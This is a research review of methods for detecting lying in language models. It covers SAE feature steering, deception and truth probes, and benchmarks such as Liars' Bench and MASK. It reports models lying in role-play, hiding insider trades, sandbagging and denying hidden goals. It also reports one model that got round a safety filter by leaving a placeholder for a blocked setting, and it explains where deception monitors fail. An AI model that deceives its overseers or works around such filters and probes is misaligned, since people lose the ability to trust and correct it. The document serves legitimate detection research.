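The team steered Llama 3.3 70B using an SAE from Goodfire, whose dashboard can set a feature from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (fully amplified). They tried more than 100 features related to deception, concealment and identity, but the model, as leader of the Slugs, kept claiming to be a Snail. For example, it did so with "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to −1 and to +1. By contrast, turning down "Bananas and banana-related concepts" did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

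The banana comparison is weaker evidence against the "deception" features than it seems. As with Steerling-8B's labels, suppressing a topic mainly removes words about it, and "I am a Snail" contains no words about deception. Suppressing a feature would prevent the lie only if that feature influenced the model's choice between "Snail" and "Slug".

There were three partial exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes stopped the lying but left the model barely coherent. Only one feature produced guilty confessions when amplified, and its name was about grammar: "Articles and linking words in formal declarations". The confessions read like public apologies. Amplifying "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

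These steering tests are preliminary. The researchers had no computing budget and do not report how many trials they ran for each setting. They also suggest that lying might depend on features the model needs to play the game. If so, some of the incoherent answers could come from suppressing features that lying does depend on.

Steering a model away from lying may still be possible with directions that aren't chosen by feature name. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) derived directions from the difference between deceptive and honest responses in a similar model, Llama 3.1 70B. In a small set of scenarios where the model had made something up, steering against these directions made 86% or 97% of responses honest, depending on which examples supplied the direction. Random directions made 35% honest, so steering experiments need this control.

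### How a feature gets its name

Automatic labels favour topics because the language model that writes them sees only text. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) explains that this labeller usually gets the tokens with the highest activations and the words around them. If a feature tracked the model's own lies, it might never activate for that reason on a collection of web pages, because the model isn't telling anyone anything while it reads them. The feature's strongest activations might instead come from novels in which a character lies, and the labeller would call it something like "dishonest characters in fiction". Even if the collection included the model's own speech as leader of the Slugs, the labeller would need to know the model's role to recognise "I am a Snail" as a lie.

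Labels based only on a feature's strongest activations can also mislead, because the feature may respond to different things at lower strengths. Labels can also be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), which uses Llama 3.1 8B to re-examine Anthropic's claims about features, takes its title from one such mismatch. Zheng and colleagues use a language model to filter out features with unclear or incorrect labels before relying on the remaining features.

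A search for "deception" among such labels therefore finds features whose strongest examples another language model classified as deceptive. If these features stay inactive during a lie, the label may be wrong, or it may correctly describe a topic that doesn't come up in the lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues cannot tell these cases apart, and they acknowledge that the labels may be wrong.

### Insider trading without labels

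In another experiment, the team ignored the names. They wrote 149 prompts by recombining phrases from the insider-trading study and gave them to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They then sorted its responses into "engagement", where the model made the illegal trade, "helpful", where it found the trade but did not make it, and "refusal", which covered everything else. For each feature, they calculated

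|average activation for engagement − average activation for refusal|

and ranked the features by the result. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, engagement and refusal formed visibly separate clusters. They concluded that unlabelled activations contain information about compliance that the labels miss.

The top features included "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". All of these would suit a text in which somebody places an order for shares. None concerns dishonesty, and the two groups did not necessarily differ in honesty, because a model can make an illegal trade without lying about it.

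The separation may also come from the prompts. Each prompt combined different phrases, and some combinations presumably made a trade more likely. If prompts with more detail about order sizes led to more trades, a feature for quantity fields would separate the groups even if it had no connection to the model's decision. The researchers describe sorting the 70B model's responses, yet features from an 8B model also separated the groups, which is consistent with this explanation. The 8B model had not made those decisions, so its activations could only reflect the text.

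Comparing many responses to a single prompt would remove differences in prompt wording, but a response that places a trade would still contain different words from a refusal. Other work gives little reason to expect sparse features to be especially good at detecting lies. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, got weaker detectors from sparse features than from raw activations, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear gain from using them.

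### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

The bias towards topics might come from the features themselves as well as their names. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) derive the SAE's training objective from a topic model, a statistical model that treats each document as a mixture of topics. In Latent Dirichlet Allocation, the best-known topic model, a document might be 75% astronomy and 25% cooking, with each word drawn from one of those topics.

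Girrbach and Akata replace the words with vectors. Each topic has a direction, and a document consists of many contributions, each of which picks a topic and adds a vector of random length pointing roughly in that topic's direction. The sum is the document's embedding, D. They then assume that the contributions are numerous and small, that each points exactly in its topic's direction, and that the total strengths of different topics are independent. This gives

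D = Wa + noise

where the columns of W are the topic directions and the entries of a, which cannot be negative, are the strengths of the topics. With suitable assumptions about how strengths are distributed, the most probable a for a given D is the one that minimises

‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term measures how badly the topics rebuild the embedding, where σ is the size of the noise. The second term penalises the total strength of the topics, scaled by β. Suppose there are two topics with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), D is (3, 1), and σ and β are both 1. The best strengths would be 3 and 1 without the penalty, but the penalty reduces them to 2 and 0, so the weaker topic drops out. A common type of SAE is trained in the same way, with one penalty for errors in rebuilding an activation and another for the total strength of its features.

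The mathematics doesn't establish the researchers' inference that features are "thematic components rather than steerable directions". A "topic" in these equations is anything that adds a vector to the embedding. If lying shifted a model's activations in a consistent direction, that direction would count as a topic too. Girrbach and Akata themselves note that embeddings also contain information about sentiment, length and style. The equations describe how to rebuild a vector, not what a model's later layers do with it, so they can't show whether changing a feature changes behaviour. Zheng and colleagues, who also build topic models from SAE features, report that the resulting topics can steer a model's writing.

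Girrbach and Akata's experiments show that SAEs are good at finding subject matter. They trained SAEs on embeddings of news stories, reviews and tweets, then turned the features into lists of words. With 50 topics, a language model asked to spot an unrelated word inserted into a list succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 45% for lists from the best rival method. But each embedding summarised a whole document that the embedding model had not written. A model's activations while it lies might contain directions that such embeddings lack.

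### Named features that followed behaviour

Several studies have found that features with relevant names can affect or track what a model does. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B with groups of features for deception and role-play, including the "tactical deception" feature that failed in the game. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. However, a model can repeat a misconception without representing it as false, so the lower score could reflect more mistakes instead of more lies. This comparison also doesn't show whether turning the features down raised the score above the unsteered model's.

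How researchers choose features seems to matter. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) tried to give the same Llama model a manipulative personality. They found one set of features by searching labels for words like "Machiavellian", and another by comparing the model's activations when it answered questionnaires as a ruthless character and as a kind one. The sets did not overlap. Both raised the model's scores when it described its own personality, but only the second changed what it chose in invented situations, raising its score from 1.38 to 2.15 on a five-point scale of antisocial choices. The study is small, with five trials per condition, but it supports the suspicion that a label search finds features for talking about a trait rather than acting on it.

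Neither set made the model lie more. Instructing the model to act as a Machiavellian character raised the antisocial score to 4.83 but did not change its answers in the study's main lying task either, so the task may have been too insensitive to detect a change.

Choosing features by comparing responses can also select ones that track wording rather than deception. The forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compared responses in which a model hides an objective it was trained to have with responses in which it admits the objective. The post inspected two of the features that were more active during concealment. One responded to stock phrases like "As an AI language model", and the other to compliments like "That's an excellent question".

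In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Turning down the features "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information" in the small model Qwen3-4B made it reveal a password in every case where it had withheld it, compared with 46% for other pairs of features. But the prompt told the model that the password had to stay hidden, so the model was "deceiving" by following an instruction about secrecy, and the topic of secrecy was present whenever the model withheld the password. The researchers had also kept only features that changed the model's output when steered.

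Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes an example closer to lying. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it said it had, although it cannot forget a word that is still in the conversation. Among the features active just before the answer, they found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which a search for "deception" would not have found. Amplifying this feature made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

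The strongest counter-example comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's testing. A safety filter stopped an early version of the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, but then left a place in the script for the setting and planned a comment telling the user to add it. While it wrote out this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active. The text mentioned none of these things, so vocabulary alone cannot explain why the features were active.

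Anthropic found these features useful for monitoring, but they still responded to topics. When the company used features to search training transcripts for misconduct, it had to discard cases in which the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. In the script case, a tool that translates activations into sentences suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around the filter but not a belief that doing so was wrong. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often such features stay inactive during similar behaviour.

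The same document makes failed steering harder to interpret. In another session, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched for login credentials. Turning the feature down made the model work by ordinary means, but turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misconduct and stronger amplification reduced it. DeLeeuw and colleagues report their results at the ends of the dashboard's range, where such an effect could be easy to miss.

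## A probe trained on instructions to lie

Researchers can detect lying without searching for a feature already labelled as lying. They instruct a model to be honest or dishonest and train a probe on the difference in its activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed a version in which neither the topic of the text nor its truth reveals the label (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, 2025). Several later studies build on their probe or use it as a baseline.

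### One statement, two instructions

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes the method, which starts with a list of short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Each statement appears twice, under different system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation). One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. The researchers insert the statement themselves as the model's reply, so the reply is identical in both cases.

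They record h at one layer for all the statement's tokens except the last five. The training data might therefore include activations only for "The blue whale is the", when the sentence could still turn out true or false. They label each example "honest" or "dishonest" according to its instruction and fit a linear probe to these labels with logistic regression. To score a new reply, they average the probe's scores over the reply's tokens.

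Every statement appears under both instructions, so a probe that detected only whales, or only whether the statement is true, would be right half the time. To do better, it has to rely on whatever the instruction changed in the activations, which the researchers hope is an intention to deceive.

The filler-text experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests that the probe could instead be detecting the model's representation of the earlier instruction. The training data also contains no lies that the model chose to tell, because the researchers supplied every reply. The probe's value as a lie detector therefore depends on how well it works on replies that models write themselves.

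### From 96% to 73%

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on such replies, including ones in which a model hides its insider trading or deliberately underperforms. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. In the UK AI Security Institute study *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. Correcting the error lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

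The error was in how the released code set the threshold. The code pooled the tokens from all the ordinary replies and took the 99th percentile of their individual scores. The correct method averages the token scores within each reply and sets the threshold so that 1% of these averages exceed it.

This can make the threshold too low when high-scoring replies are short. Suppose 98 replies have 100 tokens each, and every token scores 0.2 or less. Two other replies have five tokens each, with average scores of 0.90 and 0.95. The short replies contribute 10 of the 9,810 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pool is at most 0.2 and the probe flags both short replies. To flag only one reply in 100, the threshold would have to be above 0.90. A lie that scored 0.6 would exceed the faulty threshold but not the correct one.

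The correction doesn't affect the probe's AUROC, which was above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading. The gap between AUROC and detection rate can be much larger. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation by AI agents. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. The study replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so the probe used activations from the model that read the falsehoods, not the one that wrote them.

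### False alarms on fiction and role-play

A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies may flag a much larger share of another kind of text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that the standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, and Parrack and colleagues (2025) earlier found false alarms on fiction and role-play. Levy (2024) examined a related detector and concluded that it separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction, better than it separated honesty from lying.

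The training data may explain this. A model playing a dishonest person and a model writing a story about dragons are both about to write sentences that they represent as false. The honest examples are all plain statements of fact, so the probe has no examples from which to learn the difference between lying and storytelling. Flagging the story is arguably correct if a lie is any statement that the speaker believes to be false, but it doesn't help an operator who wants to know when a model is misleading its user.

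These false alarms could outnumber all the others. Suppose 5% of a million conversations involve fiction, and the probe wrongly flags a fifth of those and 1% of the rest. It would raise 10,000 false alarms on fiction and 9,500 on everything else. Adding stories and role-play to the honest examples might reduce the problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also reports control probes trained on contrasts such as role-play and joking, whose scores formed a separate cluster from those of the deception probes. This suggests that the activations contain information that could separate pretence from deception.

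### Two thousand probes

To find out which choices affect such a probe most, the same researchers trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens each probe read. They used analysis of variance, which divides the variance in the probes' AUROCs into shares associated with each choice. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%, which left 23.6% unexplained. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0% and the facts for 4.5%.

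Switching between sets of facts made little difference, even though the sets covered different domains and took different logical forms, such as comparisons, causal chains and negations. The probe's direction is therefore unlikely to represent a topic, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a label for a state instead.

A probe can transfer across topics without detecting lies. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about geography, science or history separated lies from honest answers in each of the other subjects with an AUROC of 1.000. But every lie followed a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so a probe that detected only the game prompt would also have scored 1.000.

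The 70.6% also depends on how widely the instructions and the training text varied. The instructions ranged from telling a white lie to fabricating evidence, while the text was nearly all short statements about the world. Training on sales talk or personal advice might have made the choice of text matter more. Still, the result shows that "be dishonest" is not a neutral way to elicit deception in general, because different instructions produce probes that work well on different lies.

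### The best probe, chosen after the fact

The researchers wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy. For concealment, for example, the dishonest prompt tells the model to hide how it knows things, and for a white lie, to spare someone's feelings. They then compared the resulting probes with the standard one on ten benchmarks:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
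| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each benchmark, chosen on that benchmark | 0.797 |

The 0.797 is a ceiling, because the researchers ran all 16 probes on each benchmark and kept the highest score, which means they used the benchmark's labels to choose the probe. Even if the probes were equally good, one would score highest by chance, especially on the smallest benchmark, which has only 54 replies. An operator monitoring a live model has no labels and would have to decide in advance whether to look for concealment, bluffing or something else.

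Luck doesn't explain the whole gain, though. When the researchers split each benchmark in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also wrote new test scenarios for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe with the matching name beat the standard probe on 12 of them, so choosing a probe in advance can help an organisation that knows which kind of deception it is looking for. But on eight of the 16 kinds, at least three probes with other names did better than the matching one.

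The largest improvement came on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. On questions about facts the model knows, the standard probe usually scored honest replies higher than lies, giving an AUROC of 0.374. A probe trained on instructions to give the more convenient answer reached 0.697. Reversing the standard probe's scores would give 1 − 0.374 = 0.626, so most of the improvement comes from correcting the direction of the scores.

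One example from MASK suggests why the standard probe's scores went in the wrong direction. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that this probe may score telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the truth scored the same answer as honest.

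The 16 names also correspond to fewer than 16 distinct signals. Across all the replies, the scores for white lies, exaggeration, evasion, trickery, false alarms and forgery had an average correlation of about 0.85, although few people would put a white lie in the same category as forgery. Concealment, bluffing and overt lies belonged to a looser group, and inventing fake sources belonged to no group. A concept library that labelled each of the 16 kinds separately could therefore have several names for one direction in the activations.

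### Lies of different kinds

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench*, a collection of lies and honest replies from open-weight models, to test whether detectors work on many kinds of lies. One kind, instructed deception, resembles the standard probe's training data. The system prompt tells the model to deceive, and the model gives the wrong answer when asked whether a statement is true or false, though it normally judges that statement correctly.

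Other kinds are harder to recognise from the transcript. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the labels for several of them depend on what the same model said under neutral conditions.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* tested probes on four of these kinds, using Mistral-Small-3.1. It compared probes trained largely on outright fabrications from another dataset with probes trained on half of the examples of each kind and tested on the other half. The table gives AUROCs for activations about a fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model. The last column uses the deeper layer.

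| Kind of lie | What the model does | Trained on other lies, early layer | Trained on other lies, deeper layer | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claims a trait opposite to the one it normally claims | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender after training to assume it | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Changes its answer to a hazardous question when the user states a harmful purpose | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
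| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Apart from the convincing game, most transfer scores are near or below chance, while probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie score well. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probes in the last column read activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. But probes trained on other lies that read the same follow-up tokens scored only 0.12 to 0.55, so the question alone does not explain the gap. A probe trained and tested on one dataset can also rely on cues specific to that dataset, such as its question format, so the high scores do not prove that the model represents each kind of lie clearly.

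The scores of 0.14 and 0.13 are so low that the probes must have picked up something that is stronger in that dataset's honest replies than in its lies. The researchers propose that the model represents fabrication and false denials of knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probes learned to score assertions as lies. A fabrication asserts something, whereas the lies in this dataset are replies like "I don't know the answer", and many of the honest replies say "Yes". Such a probe would score those honest replies as more deceptive than the lies.

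Even the good result on the convincing game may not show that the probe detected lying. Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern with probes trained on instructed deception. With the most data and access to activations, AUROC averaged 0.99 on instructed deception but 0.67 on other kinds of lies. For Llama, the drop was smallest on the convincing game, where the system prompt can also include an instruction to lie, so the probe may have detected that instruction. Training on more examples of instructed deception kept improving performance on that kind of lie but tended to make transfer to other kinds slightly worse.

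Instructed deception also seems to show in the wording. In the same study, probes given only the text of the question and reply reached an average AUROC between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. A probe on activations can therefore do well on this kind of lie partly by using the same clues in the text.

Sparse features did not improve transfer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compared logistic probes trained on raw activations with probes trained on sparse (SAE) features in Gemma 2 27B. The two had the same AUROC on two kinds of lie (0.67 on the convincing game and 0.48 on harm-pressure choice), and the SAE probes scored slightly lower on the other two. However, Goyal and colleagues took the *Liars' Bench* transcripts from four models that did not include Gemma 2, and they note that the benchmark has no convincing-game transcripts from Mistral. Some of these probes were therefore probably detecting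 a model's reaction to another model's lies.

### Keeping only the parts that transfer

If a probe relies on cues specific to its training set, discarding some of the information in the activations might make it work better on other data. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, training probes on role-playing scenarios and evaluating them on insider trading and sandbagging.

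They used principal component analysis to find the directions, or components, along which the activations varied most. They kept the top 100, then searched for a small subset that would transfer, at each step adding the component that most improved the probe's score on the new task. The probe's weights always came from the role-playing data, but they used labelled examples from the new task to choose the components.

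Between 8 and 15 components were enough to raise the probe's AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 in a test where the model reports to its manager after insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on the new tasks did only slightly better. The role-playing data therefore contained useful directions, but ordinary training gave too much weight to other directions.

Like the 0.797 in the previous study, these scores depend on answers from the new task. To avoid this, Yoo and Skapars had a language model choose components using only role-playing data. For each component, the model read the eight examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The 19 components with the top rating in two separate runs raised AUROC to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports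 but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

Automatic labels were useful here, even though a search for features named "deception" had mostly failed in *The Secret Agenda*. The labels described patterns of behaviour rather than topics, such as denying or deflecting instead of giving details. These patterns are not states of belief, since honest people also deny things. A model that sandbags on a test might give a wrong answer without denying anything, which could be why the method helped less there.

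The components also differed between tasks. When the search used answers to select them, it chose only five for more than one task and none for all three. This could mean that the tasks involve different kinds of deception. But several components may carry overlapping information, so the search could have picked different components that carry the same signal. The experiment covered one model and one training set.

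### One state or many

Lying under pressure, concealing knowledge and playing a dishonest character might be different states, in which case a concept library needs a label for each. Or they might share one state, which is confounded with instructions, roles and styles of reply in current training data. Failure to transfer is consistent with both explanations, because a probe can miss a shared signal if another signal in its training data is easier to learn.

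Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the readings are compatible. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true from false claims of five types, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional characters. Probes trained on one type generally worked on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on lies that agreed with a user's mistaken view, and about the same when a prompt asked the model to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. It is debatable whether that last case is really a lie.

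A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one dataset often fails to find it.

However, a direction that works everywhere may combine several separate signals rather than track a single state. Suppose factual lies shift the activations by (1, 0) and flattering lies shift them by (0, 1). A probe with w = (1, 0) detects only the factual lies, and one with w = (0, 1) detects only the flattering lies, but a probe with w = (1, 1) gives both a higher score. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions might be combinations of this sort.

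They looked for more specific directions by removing the general ones. Replacing an activation h with h − (h·v)v removes its component along the unit vector v. After removing several directions that worked across datasets, they could still train probes that scored well on one dataset and close to chance on the rest. The activations therefore contain both information specific to particular kinds of falsehood and information useful across them.

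When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, while the general direction reduced it. One would expect this if the model used the specific signals and the general direction were only a convenient summary for the probe. But the effects were small, and a test on factual questions favours directions from factual data.

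The best evidence that training data is the limiting factor comes from *Telling FIBS*, which trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. Most of these end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The paper paired honest and deceptive earlier answers with both "Yes" and "No" replies, so "Yes" is a lie in some transcripts and true in others. To do well on these examples, a probe has to combine the wording of the final reply with whether the model lied earlier, because neither is enough alone.

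In nearly all the training examples, the falsehood contradicts something in the transcript or a well-known fact. The researchers then tested the probe on lies that could not be detected from the transcript. Two models denied having a hidden goal in the same words, but only one had been trained to have it. The probe separated the lying model from the honest one with an AUROC of 0.995. This result is hard to explain if every kind of lie has a completely separate representation, although the probe could have detected other differences that came from the models' training.

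Varied training data alone does not guarantee such results. Cooney and colleagues retrained the standard probe on the more varied instructions from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, then tested it on 31 models prompted to lie about trivia. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with gains on some models and losses on others. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best option, though that mixture had only 1,000 examples.

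*Telling FIBS* used far more data and a more powerful probe, so the comparison does not show which change mattered. Its best probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens at once. Such a network could learn one signal for lying, or several that it switches between depending on the conversation. Even if it has learned only one, it does not provide a single direction that a concept library could store as "lying".

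## What it takes to show that a model believes otherwise

One way to detect lies is to compare what a model says with what it believes. Truth probes are meant to detect those beliefs. Researchers train them on true and false statements instead of honest and dishonest instructions, hoping to find a direction that represents whether the model takes a statement to be true. A concept library could store such a direction as a single entry, which would represent a state of the model regardless of the statement's topic.

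Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because a model can deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably do this.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

A model might represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. A writer who mentions the claim "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, is fairly likely to add that this is an old misconception. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) tested this idea with 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. Most of the false statements used a fact from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". A small neural network was trained to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations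 on five topics, then tested on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for another. The same kind of network trained on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older language model, reached only 54%.

Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain that it uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". A model that represents one of these as true should represent the other as false. If a probe gives the two statements probabilities p₁ and p₂, training minimises

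(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term pushes the probabilities to add up to 1. The second pushes the smaller one towards 0, so that the probe can't output 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards near-certainty even if the model is uncertain.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%. But the formula doesn't refer to truth, so a probe could get a loss of zero by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on a 33-billion-parameter model from Meta, most of their probes learned to do this, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

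The supervised probes also failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for the same model, and they were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

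An accuracy well below 50% suggests that the probes had learned to detect something that stays the same when "not" reverses the truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest in *The Geometry of Truth* that this may be close association. Beijing and China are closely associated whether a sentence says that Beijing is in China or that it isn't. In one of the middle layers of Llama 2 13B, they found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction separating true from false negations of those statements. True and false statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but in the same direction in the 70B model, so larger models seem to have a more general representation of truth.

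Negated statements also help to distinguish truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", a model still gives "France" the highest probability as the next word, so true negated statements tend to be less probable than false ones. A probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements can't simply be measuring how probable the text is.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failures on negation came from weak models, not from the probes. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on negations. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above chance (0.5) as a success, which is a low standard for a lie detector.

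Levinstein and Herrmann raise a further objection that applies even to a better model. To label training data, researchers need statements whose truth they are sure of. Nearly all the true ones will also be commonly believed and easy to verify online, so a probe could learn either of these properties instead. Adding true statements that hardly anyone believes to a dataset, and labelling them correctly, is much harder than adding negated statements.

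How a truth direction forms might also matter. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* shows one way this can happen in a very small model. In its training data, true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so representing truth helped the model predict what came next. A direction that formed this way could represent how reliable a document is, which may differ from what the model would rely on when acting.

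### Two properties that always coincide

Close association matched truth on the ordinary statements but not on the negated ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a similar problem with probes trained on honest answers and then applied to deceptive ones. In its experiments, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter the model is about to write.

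To see the problem in a simplified case, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, first the true bit and then the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the true bit, and one with weights (0, 1) reads only the prescribed answer.

| Trial | Activation | Truth probe's score | Answer probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Ally, bit is 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
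| Rival, bit is 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Both probes are perfect on ally trials, so more ally trials could not distinguish them. On rival trials, the first has an AUROC of 1 for detecting the true bit and the second an AUROC of 0. A researcher who had unknowingly trained the second probe might conclude that the model stops representing the truth when it lies, although the first number still encodes it.

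Adding rival trials, labelled with the true bit, to the training data rules out the answer probe but doesn't single out the truth probe. A probe with weights (1, 0.5) would also separate the two values perfectly, scoring 1.5 or 1 when the bit is 1 and 0 or 0.5 when it is 0.

The main experiment used Gemma 2 9B, which the researcher had trained with rewards until it gave a false answer on every rival trial. At the last layer, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from separating the two properties. It does show that the truth can be fully recoverable from the activations even when some probes score near zero.

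Training on ally trials alone doesn't always produce a reversed probe. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 system prompts, comparing one probe reused for every prompt with probes retrained for each prompt. For one prompt, both probes scored perfectly on ally trials, but on rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the reused one 0.986. Testing them on more honest answers would not have shown which one to trust.

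The same ambiguity might explain some of the below-chance scores in other studies, such as the standard deception probe's 0.374 on part of MASK, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* does not test this. In its main experiment, the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe might be detecting a retained copy of the prompt. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of trial still reached 1.000, but only in later layers, which suggests it was detecting a result the model had computed. However, none of the models in this version deceived rivals reliably, so the experiment does not show whether a consistent liar would preserve a fact it had to infer.

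### When a representation counts as a belief

Recovering the truth from a model's activations doesn't establish that the model believes it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

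Accuracy means the representation should mostly be right about things the model is in a position to know. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs would not explain it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. An interpreter would start by assuming the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but not necessarily about monetary policy. Accuracy is not sufficient, because the representation could be tracking one of the many other properties that coincide with truth on a test set.

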